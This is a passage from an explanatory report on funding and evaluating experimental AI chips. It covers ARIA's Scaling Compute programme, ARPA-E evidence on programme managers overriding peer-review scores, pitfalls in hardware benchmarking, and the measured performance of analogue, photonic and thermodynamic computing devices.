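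Directors can also fund smaller projects outside their programmes, which ARIA calls opportunity seeds. In one call for Nature Computes Better, ARIA expected to fund up to ten seeds of £10,000 to £500,000 each, from a total of £2.4 million. It has asked applicants in this field for only three pages, told them to expect a decision within about three weeks, and welcomed ideas that "align with or contradict our beliefs". Unlike a programme award, which has to serve the programme's goals, a seed can be used to test whether the director has chosen the wrong ones. ARIA's *Rolling Opportunity Seeds* (2026) opened a continuous call across four fields, including Nature Computes Better, with the same upper limit of £500,000 per seed.

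### How this differs from peer review

Most public research funders rely on peer review. Several experts score each proposal, and the agency funds proposals in order of score until the money runs out. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) traces this system to the US Office of Naval Research in the 1940s, where a manager would mail an unfamiliar proposal to a colleague and telephone for a second opinion. At first reviewers only advised the manager, and they gained the power to decide later.

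A common complaint is that panels avoid risk. Goldstein and Kearney cite an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, who found that reviewers systematically marked down more novel proposals. Evidence on whether scores predict good research is mixed. Li and Agha found that US National Institutes of Health grants with better scores produced more publications and citations. Fang and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found that the scores were predictive only near the very top.

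Evidence on managers' choices is much harder to find, because if an agency doesn't collect reviewers' scores, there is nothing to compare the choices with. ARPA-E, an American energy research agency modelled on DARPA, does collect them. Outside experts score every full proposal before programme directors, who serve three-year terms, recommend which projects to fund. Goldstein and Kearney used ARPA-E's records to measure how often directors departed from the scores.

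They studied 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which ARPA-E selected 31%. Each proposal had three reviews on average, with scores from 1 to 5. For each programme, they worked out which proposals would have won if the agency had funded the same number of projects but chosen them only by score. In a battery programme that funded nine of 74 proposals, for example, the cutoff was the ninth-highest score. They called funded projects below the cutoff "promoted".

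Of 165 completed projects, which had received $393 million in total, 55% counted as promoted by this measure. If directors had ignored the scores, the figure would have been about 69%. So the scores influenced the directors, but they still chose many projects that a panel would have rejected. One extra point in the average score was associated with a 19-percentage-point higher chance of funding, compared with about 47 percentage points under strict ranking.

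Directors were somewhat more likely to fund proposals on which reviewers disagreed. Among proposals with the same average score, an extra point in the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores were spread) was associated with a 14-percentage-point higher chance of funding. A full point is a large difference, because the typical standard deviation was only 0.74. The result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out proposals with fewer than three reviews.

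The pattern looks more like a preference for proposals with an enthusiastic reviewer than for proposals that divide reviewers. When Goldstein and Kearney considered the highest and lowest scores together, an extra point in the highest score raised the chance of funding by 16 percentage points, while the lowest score made no clear difference.

Directors were also more likely to fund proposals that reviewers described as "creative", even when the average scores were the same. The evidence for this is weaker, because the word appeared in only 2% of reviews and was one of fifteen that the researchers tested.

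### Whether the managers chose well

The promoted projects did about as well as the others in the short term. The researchers compared publications, patent applications, signs of commercial interest such as private investment, and two measures that combined these. Only two of the 15 comparisons showed a difference at the 10% significance level, which is roughly what chance would produce. Projects with a very low score from one reviewer were less likely to lead to a patent application, and less likely to lead to any of the three results.

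The comparisons are too imprecise to show that the two groups were equal. Promoted projects were 2.6 percentage points ahead on patent applications, but the margin of error is more than 20 points in either direction. The longest-running projects had started only six years before the study period ended, and it usually takes much longer to tell whether a new energy technology works.

A more basic problem is that nobody knows what the rejected high-scoring proposals would have achieved, so the study can't show whether directors chose better than a panel would have. It does show that directors used their freedom, with no obvious short-term harm to results. The paper discloses that Kearney invests for a firm that supports some ARPA-E-funded companies.

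The results may carry over only partly to AI chips. ARPA-E's directors read several outside reviews before they decided, while DARPA's managers can seek such opinions but don't have to. ARIA's rules on outside review are closer to ARPA-E's. The Good Science Project's *High-Risk, High-Reward Research* suggests that agencies experiment by letting some officials override reviewers and by funding some proposals that receive both very high and very low scores. If an agency also tracked projects chosen in the usual way, it would have the comparison that Goldstein and Kearney lacked.

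### Objections to so much discretion

ARPA-E's head formally selects the projects but almost always follows the programme director's recommendation, so a programme may reflect one person's taste. Goldstein and Kearney interviewed nine current and former ARPA-E technical staff and found that some directors mixed safe and risky projects, while others preferred risky ones throughout.

Defenders reply that a director can see the whole set of proposals, while the median reviewer in the study wrote only six reviews. A reviewer may give high marks to a good battery design without knowing that the agency has four similar ones. Directors also serve short terms, so they have little reason to avoid risky projects to protect a long career. These are good arguments for letting someone look at the portfolio as a whole, but the choices still depend on personal taste, which changes with the director every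 few years.

ARIA tries to limit the problem through its review procedure. Under ARIA's *Opportunity seed project review and selection process* (2025), reviewers work independently of the programme director, who must justify each recommendation internally. If the director has a conflict of interest, another director takes over and the original director can't see the proposal.

The process may also favour researchers who already know a programme manager. DARPA encourages researchers to discuss their interests with managers before applying, so those with existing contacts may learn sooner what the office wants. However, DARPA forbids MXO's managers to help anyone write an abstract or to tell a team to submit one. MXO also planned a Pitch Day for 2 November 2026, at which invited teams would present ideas directly to managers. Stanford told its researchers that anyone who had already led a DARPA-funded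 project was ineligible. That rule helps newcomers, although a laboratory with a long DARPA record could presumably send a scientist who had not led such a project. The event would also have been of limited use to AI-chip designers, because DARPA (2026) wanted non-electronic devices for sensing and communications.

Peer reviewers have networks too, and researchers have complained about "old boy" panels for decades. The ARPA-E study can't show whether favouritism is worse under peer review or when directors choose. Goldstein and Kearney removed identifying information before taking the data away, to protect applicants, so they could not test whether directors favoured people they knew.

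Military priorities may matter most for AI progress. An analogue chip that only made commercial chatbots cheaper would struggle to meet MXO's requirement for new warfighter capability. DARPA also considers whether a team can transfer its technology to American security agencies and industry, and may also consider the team's past transfers to foreign-controlled companies. IARPA similarly favours intelligence work, which helps explain why MicroE4AI focused on small devices in the field.

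A military funder can choose well by its own standards and still do little for the largest AI models, even though military research often finds civilian uses, as DARPA's early work on the internet and satellite navigation did. MXO's stated mission also includes economic strength, and DARPA may favour companies that share the cost of work with commercial potential. ARIA has no military mission, and Scaling Compute is the only one of these efforts that made training hardware its main target.

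## How is a new chip judged while commercial chips keep improving?

ARIA set Scaling Compute a target of cutting the hardware cost of training large AI models more than 1,000-fold, without relying mainly on the most advanced chip factories. Progress towards that target is hard to judge because commercial chips keep improving and developers keep changing how they train and run their models.

### The original target

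ARIA's *A deep dive on Scaling Compute* (October 2024) put the cost of training the largest models at over £100 million. If all of that were hardware, a 1,000-fold cut in hardware costs would bring it to about £100,000. ARIA chose 12 projects: two to simulate whole systems in software, two on links between chips, and eight on new ways of calculating. It favoured circuits that existing factories could make in large numbers.

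A developer can usually finish training a model sooner by buying more chips, so training has no single cost. For this reason, ARIA's *Scaling Compute TA4 RFP* (2024) set the target as a trade-off between time and cost on three training tasks. For each task, ARIA drew a Pareto frontier, a line along which nobody can shorten the training without paying more. A very cheap machine that took decades to train a model would not meet the target.

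The three tasks came from MLPerf, a set of standard tests run by the industry body MLCommons. An MLPerf training test fixes the model, the data and the quality the model must reach, and measures how long a system takes to get there. A chip that saves time by rounding numbers more coarsely gains nothing if the model never reaches that quality.

One of ARIA's tasks used GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights. Training it on the full dataset of 174 billion tokens would take too long for a test. According to AIwire (2023), MLPerf's organisers trained the model on part of the data and saved the result, and each competing system continues from there. Because the test covers only part of a real training run, anyone who wants the time for a full run has to extrapolate. MLPerf also measures time rather than price, so ARIA needed a separate estimate of what the hardware costs.

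MLPerf has other tests for inference, which measure how many requests a system handles and how long users wait. These tests have changed with the industry. AIwire's *MLPerf v5.0 Reflects the Shift Toward Reasoning in AI Inference* (2025) reported that a language model, Llama 2 70B, had overtaken the image classifier ResNet-50 as the model that companies most often submitted results for.

Even the newer tests leave out much of how AI is now used. Lau, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentPerfBench* that MLPerf's language tests consist of single requests, whereas an AI coding agent goes back and forth with its tools many times. In the records they used, a typical chat request had 187 tokens of input and 299 of output. A typical coding agent took 85 turns, each with about 10,000 tokens of input and 32 of output. When they switched a 70-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's H100 chips from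 chat to coding, the wait for the first token rose from 239 to 1,139 milliseconds.

### Why the target moved

By February 2025, two developments had made ARIA's target look dated. *Moving Targets in AI* (Bramhavar, 2025) explained that OpenAI had released models that reason at length before they answer, which made ever larger training runs less important. The Chinese company DeepSeek had then described more efficient ways to train models much larger than GPT-3.

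Bramhavar admitted that the programme had not specified or predicted that training would take three valuable forms: pre-training (the long first run on a large body of data), fine-tuning (later adjustment for particular uses) and what he called repetitive inference. Each makes different demands on hardware, and he thought it was hard to predict which would matter most.

Better algorithms, such as DeepSeek's, pose a further problem because they make training cheaper on the chips people already own, although Bramhavar thought that many press reports had misjudged the size of DeepSeek's savings. A new device keeps its advantage if it can run the same algorithm. But if the algorithm halves the cost on a GPU and doesn't suit an experimental analogue chip, the analogue chip loses half its advantage even though commercial hardware hasn't changed. Bramhavar wanted the programme's devices either to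 add to such advances or to make new kinds of algorithm possible.

He asked the funded teams whether ARIA should replace the cost target with a hardware specification such as operations per watt (TOPS/W). They overwhelmingly preferred cost. They argued that specifications inevitably miss much of what a technology can do, and that cost affects adoption more than any other single measure, as long as all costs are counted.

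This seems right, but cost is harder to check. A laboratory can measure a prototype's TOPS/W, while the cost of a chip that nobody mass-produces depends on assumptions about sales and how many chips on each wafer will work. ARIA asked the teams to estimate their own manufacturing and energy costs and justify the figures, so the first estimates came from people with an interest in keeping them low.

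### The benchmarking contract

The teams also wanted a continuous record of what commercial hardware costs and how well it runs current models. In a June 2024 contract notice, ARIA had originally sought groups to develop tests for the funded teams' own devices (*Scaling compute*, 2024). In its new request, it instead sought one team to track the commercial competition, for up to £2 million including tax (*Scaling Compute*, 2025).

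That team had to choose models that represented the state of the art, apply the best-known software improvements, and measure the models on commercial chips. It would then estimate the cost of pre-training, fine-tuning and inference, including on systems larger than it could test. ARIA did not want the team to train a large language model from scratch, which would have cost more than the whole contract. ARIA judged applicants on how thoroughly they would account for costs, including those of processors, links between chips, cooling and energy. The team would report every quarter until September 2027.

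The University of Edinburgh almost certainly won the benchmarking contract. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) lists a Scaling Compute contract with the university, signed in August 2025 and worth £2,059,034. The entry doesn't mention benchmarking, but the contract lasts 29 months, the same length of time ARIA had planned for the work, from May 2025 to September 2027.

In September 2026, researchers at the University of Edinburgh, its supercomputing centre EPCC and Imperial College London released TEAS, a benchmark developed with funding from Scaling Compute. According to EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), it runs realistic tasks, including some in which agents use tools, on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Tenstorrent and Cerebras. It separates the time the model spends computing from the time it spends waiting for tools, and estimates the cost of renting and of buying the hardware. It has no overall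 winner because "the cheapest chip and the fastest are rarely the same".

*MoE-CAP* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark co-written by an Edinburgh researcher, found similar trade-offs. It compared systems for running mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The systems usually did well on two of cost, accuracy and performance at the expense of the third.

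TEAS covers only part of what ARIA asked for. It measures inference but not pre-training or fine-tuning, which the contract also included, and its developers still plan to add measured energy use. About four quarterly reports were due by then, but they don't appear to be public.

### From training to running

ARIA's description of the goal has shifted in the same direction. In 2024, ARIA said it was focusing on large-scale training because improvements there could create the most value. In August 2026, the programme's web page, *Scaling Compute*, still gave the goal as cheaper training. But ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026), an account published that September, says the programme set out in 2024 to make "running large-scale AI" more than 1,000 times cheaper.

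"Running" could loosely include training, but a chip that made inference 1,000 times cheaper might not help with training at all. Fractile, one of the funded companies, is developing analogue circuits for inference. An earlier version of ARIA's programme page, *Scaling Compute*, calls it an open question whether those circuits can be precise enough for large-scale training. There are good reasons to care more about inference than ARIA did in 2024, but the change also moves ARIA towards a market where it has more competitors to beat, and which it had described as already attracting plenty of commercial interest.

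### How quickly an advantage disappears

A simple formula shows what commercial progress does to a new device:

net advantage = G / (1 + g)^T

G is the device's gain over today's commercial chips, g is the yearly improvement in commercial chips, and T is the number of years before the device reaches the market. The table uses g = 40% only as an illustration. The measured rate depends on which chips, years and quantities one compares.

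| Years to market | 10-fold gain today | 100-fold gain today | 1,000-fold gain today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.6 | 36 | 364 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 19 | 186 |
| 7 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 95 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 3.5 | 35 |

Commercial chips catch up with a 10-fold gain in about seven years. A one-year seedling, a four-year research programme and two years of product development would take just as long, so a research agency that expects to wait a decade has little reason to fund a 10-fold improvement. A 1,000-fold gain would still be a lead of about 35-fold after ten years, which makes ARIA's target more reasonable than it sounds.

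How long a new chip keeps its advantage depends heavily on how fast commercial chips improve. If they improve by 20% a year, a 10-fold advantage lasts almost 13 years. If their performance doubles every year, even a 1,000-fold advantage disappears within ten years.

The formula can understate the new device's advantage because it leaves out any improvement in that device. If the device improves by a fraction h each year, the net advantage becomes G × ((1 + h) / (1 + g))^T, which stays at G when h equals g. A better link between chips might keep most of its advantage because it can connect each new generation of commercial processors, while a design that has to replace those processors doesn't benefit from their improvement.

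G and g also have to measure gains in the same thing, such as energy efficiency or cost. Software improvements also count, because they can make an existing chip faster. The research firm SemiAnalysis reruns its inference benchmark every night on hundreds of chips to keep up with these improvements.

### How a comparison can flatter a new chip

The formula is reliable only if G is accurate, and G can be inflated in many ways, such as by quoting peak speed. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that operations per second and memory bandwidth are theoretical maximums, and that they become harder to compare as chip designs grow more varied. ARIA illustrated its own 2024 target on a chart of peak performance against power.

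Figures from Lau and colleagues show how far a chip can fall short of its peak. Each second, the H100 can perform 989 trillion operations and fetch 3.35 trillion bytes from memory, so it must do about 295 operations per byte to reach full speed. In one test with a 70-billion-weight model, chat required only 51 operations per byte, which by the roofline formula limits the chip to at most 17% of its peak. A coding agent required 2,366, so memory bandwidth was not the limit.

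By the same formula, a hypothetical rival with half the H100's peak speed and twice its memory bandwidth would be twice as fast on the chat task and half as fast on the coding task. Its maker and Nvidia could each truthfully advertise the faster chip by choosing which task to report.

The number of simultaneous users also affects the result. When Lau and colleagues raised it from 200 to 320, one chat set-up completed more than three times as many requests per second, while a coding-agent set-up completed 76% fewer because it ran short of memory. These were among the most extreme cases, but they show how much a tester can change the result by choosing a convenient load. Lau and colleagues recommend raising the load until throughput stops rising and reporting the result at that point.

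Another way to inflate G is to measure only the new part, such as an analogue array without its converters and memory. Suppose that the old part accounts for a fraction f of a system's energy or cost, and that the new part is s times better. Then

overall gain = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If a new component cuts a quarter of a system's cost by a factor of 100, the total cost falls by a factor of only 1.33, before adding the converters. For a 1,000-fold cut in total cost, everything that stays the same must make up less than 0.1% of today's cost. No single component is likely to achieve that, so ARIA's target depends on changing almost the whole machine.

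ARIA's call for proposals set separate technical metrics for matrix multiplication, matrix inversion and connections between chips. That is reasonable for small teams that can't build a whole computer, but a team could meet its own metric and leave the total cost almost unchanged. Normal Computing, for example, aims to invert matrices using about a thousandth of the energy GPUs need. Success would not make training 1,000 times cheaper, because buyers also pay for the hardware and training involves many other calculations. ARIA now acknowledges that a component's gain may disappear, or become much more valuable, in a full rack of equipment, and it has set up a Scaling Inference Lab to test this.

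Low precision can make a chip look better without any new idea in the hardware. Reducing each weight from 16 bits to 4 cuts the weight data the chip must fetch by three-quarters. If fetching weights is the bottleneck, an ordinary chip can generate up to four times as many tokens per second. A fair comparison runs both chips at the same precision, or allows different precisions as long as the model's answers are equally good. Khairy took the first approach, comparing training chips from Google, Nvidia, Cerebras and Graphcore at 16-bit mixed precision. He had to work from public technical documents because academics had little access to the newer companies' hardware.

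A test on a small model can show that a chip calculates well, but not whether hundreds of such chips can exchange data fast enough to train a large model. BERT-Large, an older language model in the MLPerf benchmark, has 340 million weights and takes up about 0.7 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it fits easily in the memory of one H100. GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, so it needs at least five H100s just to hold it, and more to train it.

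Choosing the wrong chip for comparison may be the easiest mistake to make, since researchers often use whatever chip they have. If commercial chips improve by 40% a year, comparing a new device with a three-year-old chip overstates its gain by a factor of about 2.7. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) found that systems using Nvidia's Blackwell chips could serve far more coding agents per megawatt than those using the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100. So a device that beat an H100 in 2026 might still perform worse than the newer chip its customers would otherwise buy.

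## How do the funded devices compute, and how well do they work?

Most of these devices do arithmetic through physical effects instead of digital logic. Electric currents add up where wires meet, for instance, and beams of light add up on a detector, so a suitable circuit can use these effects to multiply matrices. Laboratories have run small AI models this way with nearly the accuracy of software. The measured energy savings are far smaller than the thousandfold gains developers hope for, which so far exist only as targets, simulations and projections.

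### Arithmetic inside the memory

Analogue in-memory computing stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, which is how easily current flows through it. The chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows of an array of these cells. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell equals the voltage times the conductance, so each cell multiplies an input by a weight. By Kirchhoff's current law, currents that flow into the same wire add up, so the current in each column wire is the sum of its cells' products.

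Suppose that the two rows of a tiny array carry 0.1 and 0.2 volts. The cells in the first column have conductances of 2 and 3 microsiemens, and those in the second have 4 and 1. The column currents, in microamps, are then

first column: 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.8

second column: 0.1 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6

The array does four multiplications and two additions in one step, without moving any weights out of their cells. Conductance can't be negative, so designers typically store a weight in two cells and subtract one current from the other.

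If the cell that should have a conductance of 3 has 3.1 instead, the first current rises to 0.82 microamps, which is 2.5% too high. A voltage error this small would not change a digital circuit's result, but an analogue circuit passes the error on. Such errors are common because cells are hard to set exactly, long wires lose voltage, and the conductance of some materials drifts over days or weeks.

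The rest of the computer is digital, so a converter has to turn each column's current into a number. Photonic chips need the same kind of converter, and *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) gives its energy use as about 15 femtojoules for each level it can distinguish. An 8-bit converter has 256 levels, so one reading takes about 3.8 picojoules. In the tiny array, that comes to about 1 picojoule per operation, not much less than digital arithmetic needs. In a column of 256 weights, one reading covers 512 operations, so the energy per operation falls below 0.01 picojoules. Analogue arrays therefore have to be large to save much energy, but larger arrays have longer wires, which lose more voltage.

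DARPA's OPTIMA programme funded one of the most advanced devices. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how IBM and Micron bonded a logic chip to flash memory, the type used in phones and solid-state drives. The memory cells are stacked in many layers, and the team set each cell to one of 16 conductances. The logic chip feeds in 8-bit inputs one bit at a time, and its converters count how often each column's current fills a small capacitor. The converters can also keep the charge left over after one bit and count it with the next, which noticeably reduced the error.

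The team loaded an image-recognition network with 11 million weights onto the chip and tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The chip did the matrix multiplication and software did everything else. Accuracy was 95.96%, compared with 96.39% for software alone. On the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, accuracy was 76.57%, compared with 79.8% for software alone.

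In separate tests, the chip reached 4.2 TOPS/W, with about as much error as a digital chip using 3-bit weights. The team measured power while the chip repeated a few multiplications, so the figure excludes the parts of the network that ran in software. Bramhavar put commercial AI chips at 1–10 TOPS/W in 2023, so the flash chip's arithmetic is no more efficient than a good digital chip's.

The chip's main advance is its density. It stores 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, counting only the area its working circuits need (the test chip is larger). At that density, a model with 70 billion weights would need about 14,000 square millimetres, or fewer than twenty of the largest chips a factory can print. These chips would never have to fetch the weights from a separate memory, which uses most of the energy when a GPU serves one user. The 48 layers the team tested share one set of converters,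 so they have to take turns, but each turn lasts only 360 nanoseconds.

Analogue chips have also run language models, but only very small ones. In *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip*, Mackin, Rasch and colleagues (2025) ran a model with 7.1 million weights, about a ten-thousandth of the size of the 70-billion-weight model. The chip stored each weight in about four phase-change memory cells. Across seven language tasks, average accuracy was 1.8% below the digital reference. The team had first adjusted the weights to suit the imperfect hardware, and without that step accuracy would have been about 4.4 points lower.

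Drift then caused a further loss of roughly 5% over 30 days. Recalibrating the chip cut this to less than 1%, so drift looks manageable, but a product would need to recalibrate itself in use.

An earlier IBM laboratory prototype ran a speech-recognition model with 45 million weights spread over five chips. It lacked the digital processors and working memory that a product would need, as Ambrogio and colleagues (2023) explain in *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*. Those parts would also use energy.

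### Ferroelectric and other new memories

The type of memory determines how many weights fit on a chip, how long they last and how easily the chip can change them. Flash traps electric charge inside a transistor. Phase-change memory uses heat to switch a material between a crystalline state that conducts well and a disordered state that conducts poorly. In resistive memory, a voltage forms or breaks a thin conducting path. SRAM, the fast memory inside ordinary processors, holds each bit in a small loop of transistors and loses it when the power goes off.

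Narayanan and colleagues compared their chip with five others, all using 8-bit inputs. The efficiency figures cover the memory arrays and the circuits around them, not complete computers.

| Memory | Weights per mm² | TOPS/W | Test | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked flash (2026) | 4.8 million | 4.2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.43 points |
| Single-layer flash (2022) | 410,000 | 5.2 | Detecting body poses | Not stated |
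| SRAM (2026) | 137,000 | 62.8 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Phase-change, speech chip (2023) | 66,000 | 20 | Speech recognition | 0.9 points |
| Phase-change, 64-core chip (2023) | 28,000 | 9.8 | CIFAR-10 | 0.86 points |
| Resistive (2025) | 3,900 | 20.7 | Handwritten digits | 1.6 points |

The two densest chips are the least efficient. The manufacturing processes range from 14 to 65 nanometres, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the memory itself. The SRAM chip's high efficiency figure is also somewhat misleading, because it excludes the energy needed to reload weights. The chip holds only about 130,000 weights, so a large model would have to be loaded onto it piece by piece.

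Arizona State's MicroE4AI seedling is for research on ferroelectric memory, which stores data in a crystal whose charged atoms can settle in either of two positions. A voltage moves the atoms from one position to the other, and they stay there when the power goes off. If the crystal is part of a transistor, the atoms' position changes how easily current flows, so the transistor can store a weight. Switching only some regions of the crystal gives intermediate values.

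Ferroelectric cells need less voltage than flash and less current than phase-change memory to store a value. Some versions are made with hafnium oxide, which chip factories already use. The cells' main problems are wear from repeated switching and variation from one cell to another. A very small cell contains few separate regions, so it can reliably store only a few intermediate values. Without public test results, it isn't clear how close Arizona State's team came to a usable AI chip.

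### Computing with light

Photonic chips encode inputs as the brightness of light. One common design uses interferometers, which split a beam in two, delay one half slightly and recombine the halves. The delay determines how the light divides between two exits, and that ratio acts as a weight. A mesh of interferometers can multiply a list of inputs by a matrix.

Another design gives each input its own wavelength, or colour. Each colour has a tiny ring beside the light path that sets how much of it reaches the detector. The detector does the addition by responding to the total light from all the colours. In both designs the answer is an electric current, which a converter has to turn back into a number.

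Light loss limits the size of a mesh. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues cite interferometers that each lose 0.23 decibels, or about 5% of the light. A beam may pass through 65 of them in a 64×64 mesh, so only about 3% of its light would survive, before the mesh divides it among the outputs. A crossbar, a grid that sends every input to every output, is worse. In an N×N crossbar, only 1/N² of the light from one input reaches a given output, or a ten-thousandth in a 100×100 grid.

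Rings lose less light, but they can use only a limited number of colours. Each colour needs a band about ten times as wide as the rate at which the inputs change, or 100 gigahertz at ten billion inputs per second. A typical ring responds the same way to colours 1,000 gigahertz apart, so it can handle only about ten inputs. Slowing the chip to one billion inputs per second would allow about a hundred.

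Photonic weights are also large. A compact one takes up around 900 square micrometres, over 4,000 times the area of a weight in the stacked flash chip. Storing 70 billion of them would take about 63 square metres of chip. A photonic processor for a large model would therefore have to keep loading weights from electronic memory, so it would still need much of the data movement that makes GPUs inefficient.

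Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues, with European Union funding, simulated complete photonic processors, including the lasers and converters. Even under assumptions they call optimistic, ring designs reached at most 15 TOPS/W, interferometer meshes 10 and crossbars 0.4. An IBM phase-change chip has a measured efficiency of 9.76 TOPS/W, so photonics would be modestly more efficient at best. Photonics has a clearer advantage in speed. A photonic chip might finish a small matrix multiplication in under a nanosecond, compared with 127 nanoseconds for the IBM chip.

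Several of the same researchers built the processor that the University of Heidelberg presented in April 2026. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.1% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and 72.0% on CIFAR-10. The processor fits in a standard computer rack and works with PyTorch, a common AI programming tool. It has nine inputs and three outputs, and therefore 27 weights. A neural-network layer with 512 inputs and 256 outputs would need about 4,900 passes through it.

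*Light Does the Maths* (Engineering World Company, 2026) describes a processor in which one laser supplies all the colours, modulators set the inputs and weights, and the steps between matrix multiplications stay digital. The electronics take two billion readings per second, so with 27 weights the processor can perform about 0.1 trillion operations per second, roughly a ten-thousandth of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. The article calls the hardware production-grade, which may be fair for the manufacturing process and packaging, but the processor is far too small for a modern language model.

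Other photonic chips are faster or larger. *A 262 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic AI Accelerator* (2025) describes a chip with about a quarter of the H100's peak speed, although the two chips work at different precisions. The photonic chip was 92.14% accurate on handwritten digits, 1.55 points below software. *Large-Scale Photonic Homodyne Tensor Processor* (Hamerly, 2026) demonstrates a 256×256 processor from the company Opticore. The processor avoids the size problem by receiving the weights as light instead of storing them on the chip, but the system still has to deliver those weights.

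Many efficiency figures in this field were not measured on a whole chip. In *Hardware-efficient photonic tensor core*, Ning, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a small chip that handles 4×4 blocks of weights and tested it on real images, but their figure of 17.13 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W) is an estimate for a scaled-up version. *TOMFuN*, a design partly funded by the US National Science Foundation, is projected to perform 230,730 trillion operations per second at 6.51 TOPS/W, based on simulation and analysis. Those two figures imply a power draw of about 35 kilowatts, which is too much for a small, cool chip.

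Moving data with light is easier than computing with it. An optical link sends digital ones and zeros as pulses, and the receiver only has to distinguish bright from dark, so moderate loss and noise don't corrupt the data. The link doesn't have to store weights or do precise analogue arithmetic. It also reduces the energy a machine uses for communication, which a photonic multiplier does not. These advantages may help explain why Lightmatter shifted from photonic calculation to optical links.

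### Computing with noise

Ordinary chips run at voltages high enough to keep the random motion of electrons from affecting their results, and they calculate random numbers when a program needs them. Probabilistic and thermodynamic chips build randomness into the hardware. They are meant for problems such as sampling, or drawing random examples from a distribution. Many image generators sample by starting with random static and gradually turning it into a picture.

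The basic unit of a probabilistic computer is the p-bit, which keeps switching between +1 and −1. Aadit, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits*, give its rule as

m = sgn(tanh(I) + r)

Here I is the combined input from neighbouring p-bits, r is a random number between −1 and 1, and sgn keeps only the sign of the result. If I is 0, the two states are equally likely. If I is 1, the p-bit is +1 about 88% of the time. A network of connected p-bits spends most of its time in states that satisfy many of the connections at once, so it can search for good solutions to a problem or sample from the likely ones.

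Aadit and colleagues built their machine from 18 field-programmable gate arrays, which are digital chips that users can rewire. The US Navy, the Army and the National Science Foundation were among the funders. The machine made a trillion updates per second and kept all its weights next to the circuits that used them. On a standard physics problem, its answers improved at about the same rate per round of updates as a GPU's.

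The researchers reported that a smaller machine, with six chips and about 50,000 p-bits, drew 150–180 watts and made up to 2.5 trillion updates per second, or 60–70 picojoules per update. At that speed, p-bits on one chip often used outdated information from the others. This made each round of updates less useful, but the machine still reached a rough solution 410 times faster than in its slow, careful mode, and a more accurate one 62 times faster.

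These results do not show an advantage for AI, because the tests were physics and optimisation problems. The largest physics problem also had only about three megabytes of weights, which would fit in a modern GPU's fast memory, so the GPU would avoid its usual bottleneck of fetching weights from slower memory.

These p-bits calculate their random numbers digitally, but a tiny magnet that flips on its own could supply them more efficiently. Tohoku University's *Spintronics P-Computer Ready for Scale-up* (2026) describes progress towards chips that combine such magnets with ordinary transistors, made through a programme led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Researchers had to assemble earlier prototypes by hand.

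*Spintronic Bayesian Hardware Driven by Stochastic Magnetic Domain Wall Dynamics* (2026) reports a ten-million-fold gain over ordinary circuits on an overall measure of device performance. The gain applies to generating random numbers, which is only part of what a neural network does. In the CIFAR-10 test, the team fed random numbers measured from real devices into a simulated neural network.

### Inverting a matrix with noise

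Thermodynamic chips can also use noise to invert a matrix, which is the main step in solving many sets of equations. *Digitally Optimized Initializations for Fast Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains the method with a set of coupled oscillators, which behave like weights joined by springs. The strengths of the couplings represent a matrix A. Noise shakes the oscillators, and once they settle into a steady pattern of fluctuation, the way they move together gives the inverse:

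covariance = kT × A⁻¹

The covariance measures how much each oscillator varies and how closely each pair moves together, and kT measures the strength of the noise. Suppose kT is 1 and A is a 2×2 matrix with 2s on its diagonal and 1s elsewhere. The inverse of A has 2/3 on its diagonal and −1/3 elsewhere, so each oscillator should have a variance of 2/3, and the two should tend to move in opposite directions.

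The device has to measure these averages from random motion, which takes time. By ordinary statistics, estimating a variance to within about 1% takes around 20,000 independent readings, and each extra decimal place takes 100 times as many. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) notes that the field lacked a proper theory of how energy, time and accuracy trade off, and develops ways to control the system that come close to the best possible trade-off.

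The company Normal Computing built the first working example. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (Melanson, Abu Khater and colleagues, 2023) describes a board of eight connected oscillating circuits that was used to invert matrices. A laptop can easily invert an eight-by-eight matrix, so the board was only a test of the principle. According to Quanta Magazine's *Thermodynamic Computers Go With the (Energy) Flow*, natural noise was too weak to drive the circuits, so the researchers added more from a random-number generator. Adding noise used energy, so the board could not demonstrate the promised energy saving.

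ARIA then funded Normal through Scaling Compute. ARIA's *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) says the project began in October 2024 and that the resulting chip, CN101, passed its first test in August 2025. ARIA calls the chip a first step towards a 1,000-fold gain in energy efficiency, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how far the approach can scale or whether it will work across different models.

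Coles (2026), who works at Normal, explains in *AI Inference Needs New Hardware* that CN101 uses standard digital circuits instead of the earlier board's analogue ones, which makes it easier to manufacture. One chip generated images of handwritten digits. Six chips together generated CIFAR-10 images, with a pixel error of about 0.06 compared with a conventional calculation.

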